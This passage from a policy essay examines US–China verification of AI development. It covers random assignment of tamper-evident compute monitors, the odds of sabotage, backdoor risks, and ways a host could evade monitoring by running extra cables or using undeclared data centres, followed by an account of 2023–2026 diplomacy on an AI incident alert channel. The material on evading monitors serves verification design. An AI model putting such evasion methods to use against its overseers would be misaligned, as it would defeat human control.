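Each side takes eight of the 40 monitors home and dismantles them. The two sides install 20 of the other 24 in data centres and keep four as spares. To decide which monitor goes where, each team writes a number from 0 to 39 and seals it in an envelope. They open both envelopes, add the numbers, and subtract 40 if the total is 40 or more. The result is the number of the next monitor to be assigned, and they draw again if that monitor has already been assigned. If at least one team picks its numbers at random and neither sees the other's in advance, nobody can steer the result. American and Soviet negotiators used a simpler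 version of this method for measuring nuclear explosions, with two identical sets of equipment, one for use and one for the host to examine.

Random selection makes sabotage much less attractive. Suppose one team rigs ten of the 40 monitors during assembly. A particular data centre has a 25% chance of getting one of them, but the other side has a 92% chance of taking at least one home. If the team rigs only one monitor, it has just a 2.5% chance of reaching the chosen data centre, and the other side has a 20% chance of taking it home. The other side would still have to notice the change, but it could compare each monitor with seven others that are supposed to be identical.

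The comparison would not reveal a flaw that all 40 monitors shared, such as a backdoor in their common design or in processors from a single factory. The two sides can protect themselves against this only by studying the design and using processors from several makers.

The host's staff install the monitors while the inspectors watch, so that no foreigner touches the cables. Both sides attach seals that show whether anyone has opened the case. The host then runs two short jobs, one just below the limit and one just above it, to prove that the light changes. Inspectors return at short notice to check the seals and repeat the test. If a monitor breaks, the host destroys it in case it still contains traces of secret data, and the two sides draw a replacement from the spares.

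Even a perfect monitor could miss cheating, because the host might run extra cables around it or train the model in an undeclared data centre. Bucknall and colleagues suggest backing up these tools with other checks, such as tracing particular shipments of chips. The treaty would also need rules for responding to a red light, since a fault might have caused it.

The two states could first try these methods where little is at stake. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping later arms-control agreements. A similar trial for AI might use one civilian data centre in each country, running jobs that contain no secrets.

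### What the two governments have done

So far the United States and China have mostly agreed to talk and to warn each other, steps that have not required either country to accept the other's technology. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

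The subject came up again under President Trump at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on plans for a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. The leaders also discussed a regular dialogue on AI but did not formally set one up.

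Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that in July some former American officials argued that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The argument may help win over sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a public reason to treat any exchange as an attempt to gather intelligence. Pakistani officials could see the American questions about their warheads in much the same way.

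The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in New York in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The negotiators kept chip export controls off the agenda, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, so they did not discuss Beijing's main grievance.

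The atmosphere was poor. Less than two weeks earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, and said the Chinese government had probably known. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless.

Trump and Xi nevertheless approved both the dialogue and the alert channel in Washington a few days later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it AI.

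An alert channel carries little Trojan-horse risk, because the recipient does not have to install anything. The sender, however, risks exposing information to a rival. If an American laboratory lost control of a model, a useful alert would have to describe roughly what had failed and which systems were in danger, and Beijing could learn from both. Each government will therefore be tempted to report late or vaguely.

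The new channel's value also depends on whether officials answer it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In mid-November 2026 neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies, which are likely to be the first to know about an incident.

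The planned exchange of testing methods would go further than an alert channel. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. Best practices fall under protocols, the area in which Bucknall and colleagues see the least risk. China would have no reason to fear a backdoor if the Americans only described how they organize a test, but both sides would have to consider the risks of shared evaluations if the Americans handed over the test itself.

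Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and Trump called for more cooperation on the technology. The account does not mention testing methods. In an interview afterwards, Bessent praised the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to stay ahead, AsiaOne reports. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. None of the agreements they had announced by then committed either country to supply the other with a safety tool.

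### Would Beijing accept American methods?

There is little public evidence of what Chinese officials think of these proposals. In September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to continue the dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither statement shows whether a Chinese ministry would run an American safety program on its own computers.

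Chinese experts have been a little more specific. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the alert system required the two countries only to recognize their shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. At an unofficial meeting in Venice, Chinese and Western academics named verification as a possible area for cooperation. Such meetings have gone on for years. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, an American who had spent seven years in one on AI and national security. But the academics who favour research on verification may not have persuaded the officials who would have to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

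China's security establishment has not always rejected American safety technology. Its weapons scientists wanted American help with PALs, but the Clinton administration refused. In 2025, however, China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the risk of backdoors in a chip that Chinese companies wanted to buy. Both events would make sense if Beijing wants to understand American methods but not rely on American devices. In that case, China would be much more likely to accept a published test that its engineers can rewrite than a finished program.

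Beijing would probably also want to contribute something. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, and an exchange in which only the Americans taught would do little to change that view. China's experience with incident reporting, which Elmgren thinks the United States could learn from, would be a good first subject. China would then be the supplier, and American officials could read everything it offered without installing anything.
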